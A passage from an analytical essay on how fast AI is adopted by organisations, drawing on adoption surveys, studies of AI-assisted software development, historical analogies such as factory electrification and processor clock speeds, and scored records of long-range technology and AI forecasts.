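
The insurer therefore needs about 3,000 claims without a serious mistake to be fairly sure that the agent makes fewer than one per 1,000. At 50 claims per working day, this takes about three months. A hospital that sees one relevant patient a day would need eight years, while a software company can run 3,000 automatic tests in minutes. A better model is more likely to pass, but the hospital would still have to wait for enough patients. Strictly speaking, each new model also has to restart the test, so a plateau in model quality would make this step easier.

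Tests on old records can mislead as well. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a sepsis prediction tool sold by the medical software company Epic. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions on old records were partly based on diagnoses doctors had already made.

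Adoption is much faster where a person can check the output at a glance. According to Lynch, tools that write clinical notes from patient visits spread widely in 2025, and physicians reported spending up to 83% less time on notes. A doctor who has just seen the patient can correct a bad note immediately. The evidence for other clinical uses is thin, since only 5% of more than 500 studies used real clinical data.

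Once the insurer trusts the agent, it has to redesign jobs. If the agent settles the easy claims, staff handle only difficult ones, so the old targets for claims per day no longer make sense. New employees used to learn on the easy claims and now need other training. Managers can change a target in a week, but retraining people and hiring for different skills take years.

Liability and regulation tend to change most slowly. If the agent wrongly refuses a claim, the insurer, the company that built the agent and the developer of the model may each blame the others. A court can settle this only after someone is harmed and sues. American regulators supervise software that counts as a medical device, and the EU's AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk uses. Public institutions can also delay a change for decades, even when everyone agrees that it is overdue. *A guide to understanding AI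 as normal technology*, a follow-up that Narayanan and Kapoor published in September 2025, gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology.

### The argument that institutions set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish the invention of new methods, such as language models, from the development of products, a person's or firm's decision to use one, and the wider spread of that use. Use can't spread as suddenly as methods can improve, because people have to change their habits and organisations have to change their structure, often by trial and error and separately in each industry.

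Part of their evidence comes from about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting child maltreatment. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. This supports their argument for high-stakes decisions but is weak evidence about office work, where mistakes are less serious.

They also point out that people can have access to a technology without using it much. Almost a year after OpenAI put reasoning models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using one on any given day. But according to the same guide, use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. One product change removed much of a delay that had looked like human habit, which suggests that some barriers to adoption are weaker than they appear.

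Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so their argument doesn't depend on a plateau in model quality. They told readers who liked their essay more after GPT-5 disappointed them that those readers might have misunderstood it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, companies will still be adopting the models of 2026 well into the 2030s, and use will keep growing whether or not better models arrive. By the same reasoning, slow adoption isn't evidence that models have stopped improving.

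Critics object to comparing AI with earlier technologies. In the 2026 reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is logically fair, because a technology that starts as slowly as electricity and computers did might later spread much faster than they did. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

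### Whether agents can do the integration

A more practical objection is that capable agents could do much of the integration themselves. They can write software that connects two databases, work out what an old undocumented program does, and write tests for its replacement.

In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the claim with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google released neither the code nor the logs. The agents might also have copied an existing system, since simple operating systems are a common student project. They still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Connecting an insurer's databases is a smaller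 job than writing an operating system, but it depends more on facts that only the insurer knows.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, compare knowledge work to a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. AI shortens the execution in the middle, while the other two layers are hard to automate. Much of integration is also execution, so agents should speed it up, but only up to a point. A 24-month project might include 8 months of technical work and 16 months of approvals, trials and training. If agents cut the technical work to one month, the project would still take 17 months, and even perfect agents could save only one more.

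This calculation assumes that the organisation keeps its old procedures, but it might shorten the trials or let one AI system check another. A new insurer could also design its procedures around agents from the start and win customers from older firms, changing how the work is done before those firms reorganise. It would still need a licence, capital and customers' trust, which take years to obtain, but not the decades that an old institution can take to reform.

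### How far use has spread

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. The share that do rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The wording of the question did not change over that period, so it does not explain the rise.

An S-curve is easier to use here than it was for time horizons, because this measure has a known maximum of 100%. On such a curve, the odds that a firm uses AI, $p/(1-p)$, grow by a constant factor each year. They rose from 0.22 to 0.28 in eight months, or 46% a year. If that rate continued, half of firms would use AI by about the end of 2029 and 90% by about 2035. The estimate is rough, since a rise of three points instead of four would move the 90% date to 2038, and some firms may never have a use for AI. But at anything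 like the recent rate, adoption would keep growing for most of the decade.

The Census Bureau's 22% is far below the 88% of organisations in the AI Index, but the samples differ. The Bureau includes firms of all sizes, and most American firms are very small, while business surveys with high figures tend to reach larger organisations. Surveys of individuals also differ. Lynch reports that 28.3% of the American population has adopted generative AI, but a survey cited by Narayanan and Kapoor had already found 40% of adults using it in August 2024.

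Many of the 40% of adults who used AI in 2024 did so only occasionally, and their use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours. By August 2025 the share was 5.7%, according to Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis research cited in an opinion article in The National. If the two figures are comparable, the share rose by at least 60% in a year. This suggests that intensity of use is growing faster than the number of firms that use AI at all, although the article describes organisational change as glacial.

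The consultancy McKinsey found, in *The state of AI in 2026*, that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect of AI on operating profit was 37%, roughly the same as the year before. One would expect this if firms pay for integration before they benefit from it, but also if many of the projects don't work. The flat share could also hide larger gains at firms that already had some, because a firm is counted the same way whether AI raised its profits by 0.1% or by 10%.

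### A company that doubled its pull requests

Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because developers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code in over 30 million changes on GitHub. They estimated that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States.

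*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other developers normally review before somebody merges it. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools, so it was an unusually favourable place to attempt this.

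Pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to coworkers whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46%. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started, and most of the gain came later, as the developer used the tools more. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14% and 18%, and neither is clearly distinguishable from zero, probably because these methods treat much of the company's growth in early 2026 as a general change over time rather than an effect of AI.

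He et al. could not tell whether developers improved because they had learned to use AI or because the models had got better. The distinction matters because a gain that came from learning could continue after a plateau in model quality. Three new frontier models came out as use was rising steeply, and when the researchers entered a fictitious release in August 2025 as a test, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

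The gain was also expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7. Spending on the tool per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, even though the price of a given level of AI capability was falling quickly.

Reviewers could not keep up with the growth in pull requests. The company's total grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

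So AI took over part of the checking, as one would expect if agents can help with integration. The company also accepted less human checking than before, and it is too early to know whether that was wise. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But neither measure would detect security holes or code that becomes hard to maintain after a few years.

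Open-source projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 code repositories from AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI. The review rate for those with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a small number of heavy users probably account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI receive no explicit review before contributors close them.

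At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. Newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Either explanation implies smaller gains for large organisations that run on old software.

### From code to finished software

A pull request is still some way from a product that somebody uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through the later stages. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Their estimates cover autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone. With all three, output grew by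 these factors:

| Stage | Output after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. If the earlier output grows by a factor $x$ while human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

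$$\left[a\,x^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-a)\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here $a$ is the weight of the earlier output, and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily that output can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, a low value. With $a = 1/2$, chosen only for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and no amount of code could raise it by more than that.

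At that point, a model that only writes code faster adds almost nothing to the finished product, so a plateau in coding speed would matter little. A model whose code needs less review, or that can do more of the later work, would still help a great deal, and the bottleneck makes those improvements in frontier quality more valuable.

The 30% probably understates the gain in finished software, because the study counts releases without measuring their size, and a release can contain more improvements than it used to. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. However, customers don't seem to use more software. The number of new apps rose in at least three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or people need longer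 to find the good ones.

Not every slow result has an organisational cause. In a METR trial, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, probably because the tools were not good enough for the work. The National blames organisational bottlenecks for the slowdown, but METR tested individual developers on code they already knew well, and no company had to reorganise.

### Factories and electric motors

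The best-known precedent for slow integration is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors provided only about 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories. The share passed half around 1919 and was close to 80% by 1929.

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners had to arrange the machines by how much power each one needed, often on several floors around the engine. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else alone, which saved little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work.

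Narayanan and Kapoor use the analysis of the economic historian Paul David, who found that the benefits of electricity hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's station opened. He estimated that the spread of electric motors accounted for about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. Factories also had to change how they hired and retrain workers, who gained more autonomy.

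The electrification of factories supports slow integration much better than it supports a plateau. Motors improved and electricity got much cheaper throughout those decades, so the technology was still changing while factories adapted to it. Owners also had a good reason to wait that applies less to AI. An old multi-storey factory could remain useful for decades, so owners wouldn't tear it down just to save some power, whereas a company can replace much of its software without a new building.

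### Processors after clock speeds stalled

Processors come closer to the forecast, because one central measure of their performance did level off. That measure is clock speed, the number of steps, or cycles, a processor takes per second. Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 25 million cycles a second in 1989 and 3.8 billion in 2004, a rise of about 40% a year. In 2024 its fastest model reached 6.2 billion in short bursts, a rise of less than 3% a year since 2004.

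The cause was heat. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is roughly proportional to

$$C V^2 f$$

where $C$ is its capacitance, $V$ the voltage and $f$ the clock speed. When engineers made transistors smaller by a factor $k$, they could reduce $C$ and $V$ by $k$ and raise $f$ by $k$. Power per transistor then fell by $k^2$, and since $k^2$ as many transistors fitted on the same area, the chip got no hotter. By the mid-2000s, engineers could hardly lower the voltage any further without transistors leaking current. With $V$ fixed, the same step would leave power per transistor unchanged and multiply the heat by $k^2$.

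Chip makers put more processor cores on each chip instead. The first desktop chips with two cores appeared in 2005, and by 2024 a server processor could have 192. The fastest supercomputer was about 25,000 times as fast in 2024 as in 2004. Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet in 2006, and by 2024 that business had annual revenue of over $100 billion. Smartphone sales grew from about 120 million in 2007 to more than 1.2 billion in 2024.

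More cores could not fully replace faster ones. If a share $s$ of a program can run in parallel, $n$ cores speed it up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/n}$$

When 90% of a program can run in parallel, even 192 cores make it only 9.6 times as fast, and programmers first have to rewrite it. Jobs that consist of many separate requests, such as serving web pages, benefited far more from extra cores. If model quality levelled off, running many agents at once might likewise help some jobs far more than others.

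But clock speed was only one part of a processor's quality. A core from 2024 does several times as much work per cycle as one from 2004, so even programs that use a single core kept getting faster. The analogy is therefore closer to the view that scaling will run out and other methods will replace it than to a plateau in model quality.

### Jet airliners

Airliner speed has stayed flat for much longer. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at about 900 to 970 kilometres an hour, and the Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, cruises at about 900. Meanwhile, the number of airline passengers rose from about 310 million in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019, or 5.6% a year. New jets in 2019 also burned roughly 40% less fuel than those of 1970 to carry the same load the same distance.

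Airliner speeds levelled off even though engineers knew how to go faster. Concorde carried passengers at more than 2,100 kilometres an hour from 1976 to 2003, but it used so much fuel and made so much noise that airlines bought only a handful. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so a slightly faster airliner costs much more to run, and most passengers preferred a cheap ticket. AI models could level off for the same reason if most customers found them good enough and nobody wanted to pay for the next generation. But customers who pay for a better model, unlike passengers on a faster aircraft, may get work they could not get before at any price.

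Much of the growth in air travel had little to do with aircraft. Incomes rose, governments built airports and stopped controlling fares, and airlines learned to fill more of their seats. Aircraft speed reached a plateau, but engines became much more fuel-efficient, so someone who measured quality by speed alone would have missed steady progress in operating costs.

### The limits of these comparisons

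Anyone who picks these cases today knows how they ended, and different cases would lead to a different lesson. Chip density is the clearest example because it kept growing after clock speed, in the same industry, levelled off. A leading chip in 2024 had roughly a hundred times as many transistors per square millimetre as Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2004. Density doubled about every three years, which is slower than the two years of Moore's law but far from a plateau, although people had predicted the end of the trend for decades.

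Forecasters also kept underestimating the growth in solar installations. After inflation, the price of a solar module fell from about $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, a factor of nearly 280. The core component kept improving while the system around it grew, and each helped the other, since more installations paid for better factories.

The plateaus in processor clock speed and airliner speed are hand-picked examples, so we can't use them to estimate how likely a plateau in model quality is. They do show that the system around a core component can keep growing long after the component plateaus, so the same could happen with AI models. To estimate the odds of a plateau, a researcher would need to list core components without knowing their later history, then count how many stalled within ten years.

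Frontier models can also contribute more to the system around them than motors, processors or jet engines could. Processors helped engineers design better processors and write software, but people had to specify almost every step. An agent can write a connector to a database or review a pull request with much less instruction. If model quality stopped improving, companies could keep using agents from the last frontier model for this work, and falling task costs would let them use more of them each year. The system could then grow faster than in any of the three earlier cases, at least until most of the remaining work was decisions and approvals that organisations keep for people.

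## What scored ten-year forecasts show

Nobody can score a forecast about 2036 yet. The closest substitute is the record of older forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and researchers have checked few of them.

### What makes a forecast scorable

A scorable forecast names an event or a number, gives a date, and uses a measure that will still exist when the date arrives. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, and was about 10 parts too high. It is harder to score a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, because a chess computer might or might not count as one. Muehlhauser (2019) gives both examples in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. He found that long-range forecasters rarely said how confident they were,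 and that few had much reason to be accurate, since nobody planned to check. There was also usually no simple baseline, such as a straight-line projection, for judging how hard the questions were.

Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if its measure disappears. Several old forecasts concern Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which no longer exist, and AI tests go out of use even faster. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The best model scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and companies have since stopped reporting the score. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93%. Someone who forecast in 2020 that MMLU scores would stop rising within the decade would have been right, but only because scores had approached the highest the test allows.

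If a forecaster states a probability $f$, the usual score is the Brier score,

$$(f - x)^2$$

where $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The claim that models will soon stop getting much better cannot be scored because it has no date, measure or probability. A forecaster could instead give, for example, a 30% chance that the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by less than two points between the end of 2033 and the end of 2035.

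### How often long forecasts come true

The most famous set of scored forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. It lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was in the top two grades.

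About 45% of Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts came true. They had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected nearly all 100 to come true. His best evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave roughly even odds, "give or take a factor of five". The upper end of that range is 83%, so they must have thought the first 100 were more likely than that. On this reading, if a typical forecast was 92.5%, their Brier score was about 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

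Open Philanthropy also commissioned a larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which extracted 769 forecasts on subjects from farming to spaceflight from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Mullins could determine the outcome of only 435. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the lead time before or after the predicted date. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

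| Lead time | Forecasts checked | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% |
| 11 to 20 years | 128 | 33% |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 36% |

The success rate appears flat for lead times beyond ten years, but the scoring rule allows larger errors as lead time grows. A ten-year forecast can be off by three years and still count as correct, and a thirty-year forecast can be off by nine. The flat rate therefore suggests that errors in dates grow roughly in proportion to lead time. The ten-year group is also small, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%.

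An earlier project by the same research firm included shorter forecasts. Its analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and managed to verify 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). The journal article from this line of work, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), tested nine attributes of a forecast. Only method and lead time significantly affected accuracy, and shorter forecasts did better.

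It is less clear whether long-term forecasts beat random guessing. They did worse than a random guess in the 2013 analysis, but in Mullins's study forecasts at all three lead times did better. Muehlhauser finds neither comparison convincing, because it is hard to say what a random guess about the year 2000 would have been.

In both studies, forecasters who extended a numerical trend did best. In Mullins's sample, 48% of these forecasts succeeded, compared with 16% of those from panels of experts. But all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, which also contains some of the strangest items. One was that the army would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although soldiers had used the bazooka since 1942. Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts were the most accurate about whether an event would happen, while numerical forecasts were the most accurate about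 when. Forecasters in both studies were as likely to be too early as too late.

### Long forecasts with probabilities attached

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by writing the questions himself. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that 13 people had made in 1988 and 34 in 1997, for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. The two sets of questions were about which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would change.

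Error grew with lead time, but at different speeds. For nuclear weapons the average Brier score rose by about 0.002 for each extra year, and for borders by 0.005. Going from 5 years to 25 therefore added about 0.04 in one subject and 0.10 in the other. Some of this increase would occur even if the forecasters' judgement stayed equally good. If a share $p$ of the events happen and a forecaster always says $p$, the expected score is

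$$p(1-p)$$

which is 0.03 when 3% of events have happened and 0.11 when 12% have. More countries acquire weapons in 25 years than in 5, so the questions become harder to score well on.

Specialists in nuclear proliferation scored 0.034 on average, and other forecasters scored 0.057 (lower is better). The specialists also beat a method given the true frequency of events in advance. Specialists in border disputes did no better than other forecasters. The samples are tiny, and 65% of answers were zero, partly because the scale had no step between zero and 10%. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Frontier AI has not been slow-moving, so these results are probably closer to the best case for AI forecasts than to what one should expect.

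According to the same study, people tend to underestimate how fast a small yearly risk adds up. If the years are independent, a forecaster who thinks there is a 5% chance each year that a lasting plateau begins should put the chance over ten years at about 40%. Many people who would accept the 5% figure would find 40% too high.

### Why the field matters

Success rates varied widely between fields. Albright judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, but less than about half in every other field. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic machines did better than the rest, but could not explain why. The most encouraging of these studies, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), reports "respectably high" accuracy for forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020, with a strong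 difference between information technologies and those meant to have physical effects.

Computing forecasts may have succeeded because computing followed a steady trend for decades, so optimists turned out right. *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), an essay on the Hudson Institute's predictions, argues that someone in 1966 who extended past progress in materials, transport and medicine would have expected far more than occurred, and that only in electronics would they have expected too little. If so, the good record in computing is weak evidence of how well its forecasters would have spotted a plateau.

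*The Year 2000* also offers a first test of whether forecasts of capability, cost and deployment differ in accuracy. Its four best-rated forecasts include one of each kind: many applications for lasers (capability), inexpensive high-capacity communication (cost), and the pervasive use of computers in business (deployment). So do its four worst-rated: human hibernation (capability), inexpensive missile defence (cost), and the use of nuclear explosives for mining (deployment). The successes and failures differ much more by technological field than by kind of claim.

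A technology that works can still fail to be deployed, though, because people may not want it. The 1998 essay mentions automated grocery stores, which were feasible but unpopular. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from that period with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Forecasts of no change were neither more nor less accurate than forecasts of change, so a plateau forecast isn't more reliable just because it sounds cautious.

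### AI forecasts with about ten years behind them

Few AI forecasts are both old enough and precise enough to score. The period covered by the AI100 study's 2016 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, doesn't end until 2030. The 2026 panel compared its findings with the 2021 report, as Smith explains, so it didn't set out to score the 2016 one. Some of the 2016 report's claims can already be checked, though. The 2016 panel expected driverless transport to be commonplace soon, and repeated another report's prediction that self-driving cars would be widely adopted by 2020. In 2026 driverless taxis carry passengers in a number of American cities, but people still drive nearly all the cars on the road. The panel did better on home robots. It expected cost and mechanical reliability to limit them to narrow jobs for the foreseeable future, and they still do only narrow jobs.

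The panel saw language research moving towards systems that could hold a dialogue. It didn't foresee general assistants that write essays and programs, or that hundreds of millions of people would be using them well before 2030.

Katja Grace and colleagues gathered more precise forecasts the same year in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, about a fifth of those contacted. The researchers estimated when AI would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 narrow milestones. A third set of forecasts comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, who published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every January since.

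The cases below are the clearer ones. The survey dates are medians.

| Forecast | Kind | Forecast date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: beat the best humans at the game Angry Birds | Capability | 2019 | Not by then |
| Survey: play poker at the top professional level | Capability | 2020 | 2019 |
| Survey: fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Capability | 2022 | Not by then |
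| Survey: write simple Python programs such as a sorting routine | Capability | 2024 | 2021 |
| Survey: write a high-school essay that earns a high grade | Capability | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Survey: match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | Capability | 2050 | 2025 |
| AI100: self-driving cars widely adopted | Deployment | 2020 | Not by 2026 |
| Brooks: driverless taxis in ten major US cities | Deployment | 2025 at the earliest | Not before 2025 |
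| Brooks: driverless taxis to and from any address in part of a major US city | Deployment | 2032 at the earliest | 2024, on an ordinary reading |

The most striking error was on the Putnam competition, where the researchers' median forecast was 25 years too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90.

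Most of Brooks's dates are of the form "no earlier than", so those forecasts can fail only if something arrives early. His record is therefore good evidence about whether he was too sceptical, but nearly useless for judging whether he was too hopeful. Waymo opened its driverless taxis in San Francisco to everybody in June 2024. Passengers can travel between almost any two addresses in the service area, which Brooks hadn't expected before 2032. He also forecast that the first conversational agent to keep long-term context and avoid repetitive patterns would appear in the laboratory in 2023 and in general use in 2025. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but whether such an agent arrived earlier than he forecast depends on what counts as long-term context.

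Another long forecast about driving was a bet on autonomous vehicles that the journalist Timothy Lee and his friend Ryan Avent made in 2010. Lee reports that it expired in March 2026 and that he won. One bet between two people is weak evidence, and the result of a bet on this subject depends heavily on its wording. Someone who bet in 2010 that paying passengers would ride in cars without drivers by March 2026 would have won, but someone who bet that most teenagers would no longer need to learn to drive by then would have lost.

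In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a forecast that mixed capability with deployment. He said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software now matches radiologists at detecting some conditions on some kinds of scan, but radiologists still read the scans, and American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025.

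### Whether forecasters were too slow on capability and too fast on deployment

Many people draw this lesson from the last ten years. It would both hurt and help the forecast of a plateau, because it would suggest that experts who expect models to stall are likely to be wrong and that use will spread more slowly than enthusiasts think. The table gives the lesson some support, but less than it appears to.

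In 2026 it is too early to score every forecast. A milestone that researchers expected in 2050 may already have come early, but it can't yet have come late, so any list of the surprises so far will overstate how often progress beat the forecasts. Of the six survey milestones in the table, only the Putnam one was forecast for after 2026. The other five are a fairer sample. Three of them came early, one only just, and two came late.

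Patrick Levermore made a more complete check in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). He calculated that the researchers' answers implied about 9 of the 32 milestones should have happened by early 2023, and he judged that 10 had. Shifting every forecast later or earlier by a factor of 1.5 would have made the scores worse, so after seven years the survey showed almost no bias in either direction. But the researchers were often wrong about which milestones would happen, and their Brier score was 0.21, not much better than answering 50% to everything.

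Most of the evidence that experts expected progress to be too slow therefore comes from the years since 2022, and from language, programming and mathematics. Progress on physical tasks hasn't outpaced their forecasts in the same way. By 2022, the date researchers had predicted for a robot that folds laundry as fast as a shop worker had passed without one, although they had thought this task easier than writing an essay.

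Another possible explanation is that forecasters were too optimistic about the physical world and too cautious about everything a computer can do by itself. If so, the distinction between capability and deployment explains little of their error. The best-known deployment failures involve cars, heavy machines that can kill people and need regulators' approval, while the best-known capability surprises involve software.

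Driving allows a partial test, because capability and deployment forecasts can be compared within one field. In 2016 the AI100 panel expected sensing software to soon become better than humans at what driving requires. Waymo's published safety data show far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same areas, though the cars work only in places the company has mapped, and staff can advise them remotely. The capability therefore arrived in a limited form, later than the panel hoped, while wide adoption remained years away. For driving, the deployment forecast missed by more than the capability forecast, which is consistent with the popular lesson.

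Chatbots are the strongest counterexample. The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. No ten-year forecast from 2016 that is specific enough to score came close to predicting this. People could use chatbots on phones and laptops they already owned, without a licence or an employer's agreement.

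A person trying a chatbot is different from an insurer handing its claims over to AI. New Space Economy recommends separating technical feasibility, demonstration, operational deployment, commercial adoption and large-scale economic effect, since a forecast may be right about one and wrong about the next. ChatGPT reached an enormous number of people quickly, yet Americans used generative AI for only a few percent of their working hours in 2025. Forecasters underestimated how quickly people would try chatbots, but they may still have overestimated how quickly organizations will hand work over to AI.

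The lesson holds reasonably well for recent software capabilities and for deployment that depends on machines, regulators or reorganised work, but it fails for consumer software that is free to try. For the plateau forecast, this is stronger evidence that AI will keep spreading slowly over a long period than it is evidence against a plateau in model quality, because forecasters who underestimated progress by 2025 may overestimate it by 2035.

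### Forecasts over one to three years

Short forecasts give more data, and they have mostly underestimated capability. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid experienced forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks for each of the following years. At the time, the best model solved about 7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions for school pupils. The forecasters expected 12.7% for June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the actual score was 67.5%. They were slightly too optimistic about only one of the four benchmarks, which measures how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

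The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on earlier questions. Among other questions, it asked them when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median answer was 2035 for superforecasters and 2030 for experts. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% probability, and experts 8.6%. The institute has since run another panel, and in 2026 it said recent benchmark results again suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

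These forecasters had seen GPT-3 and, in the newest panel, developments up to 2026, so the bias persisted even as the surprises accumulated. However, the bias concerns benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and general knowledge, where a plateau would probably come last. It is also better evidence about forecasters than about models. If forecasters corrected for it by making every predicted date earlier, they would overshoot as soon as progress slowed, because they could not tell from their own record when to stop correcting.

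### Cost forecasts by experts and by trend lines

For costs, researchers can compare the judgement of experts with simple formulas. The formula called Moore's law, after the trend in computer chips, assumes that a cost falls by the same percentage every year. Wright's law links the cost $c$ to the total number of units ever produced, $x$:

$$c = a\,x^{-\omega}$$

where $a$ and $\omega$ are constants. Each doubling of total production then cuts the cost by the same percentage.

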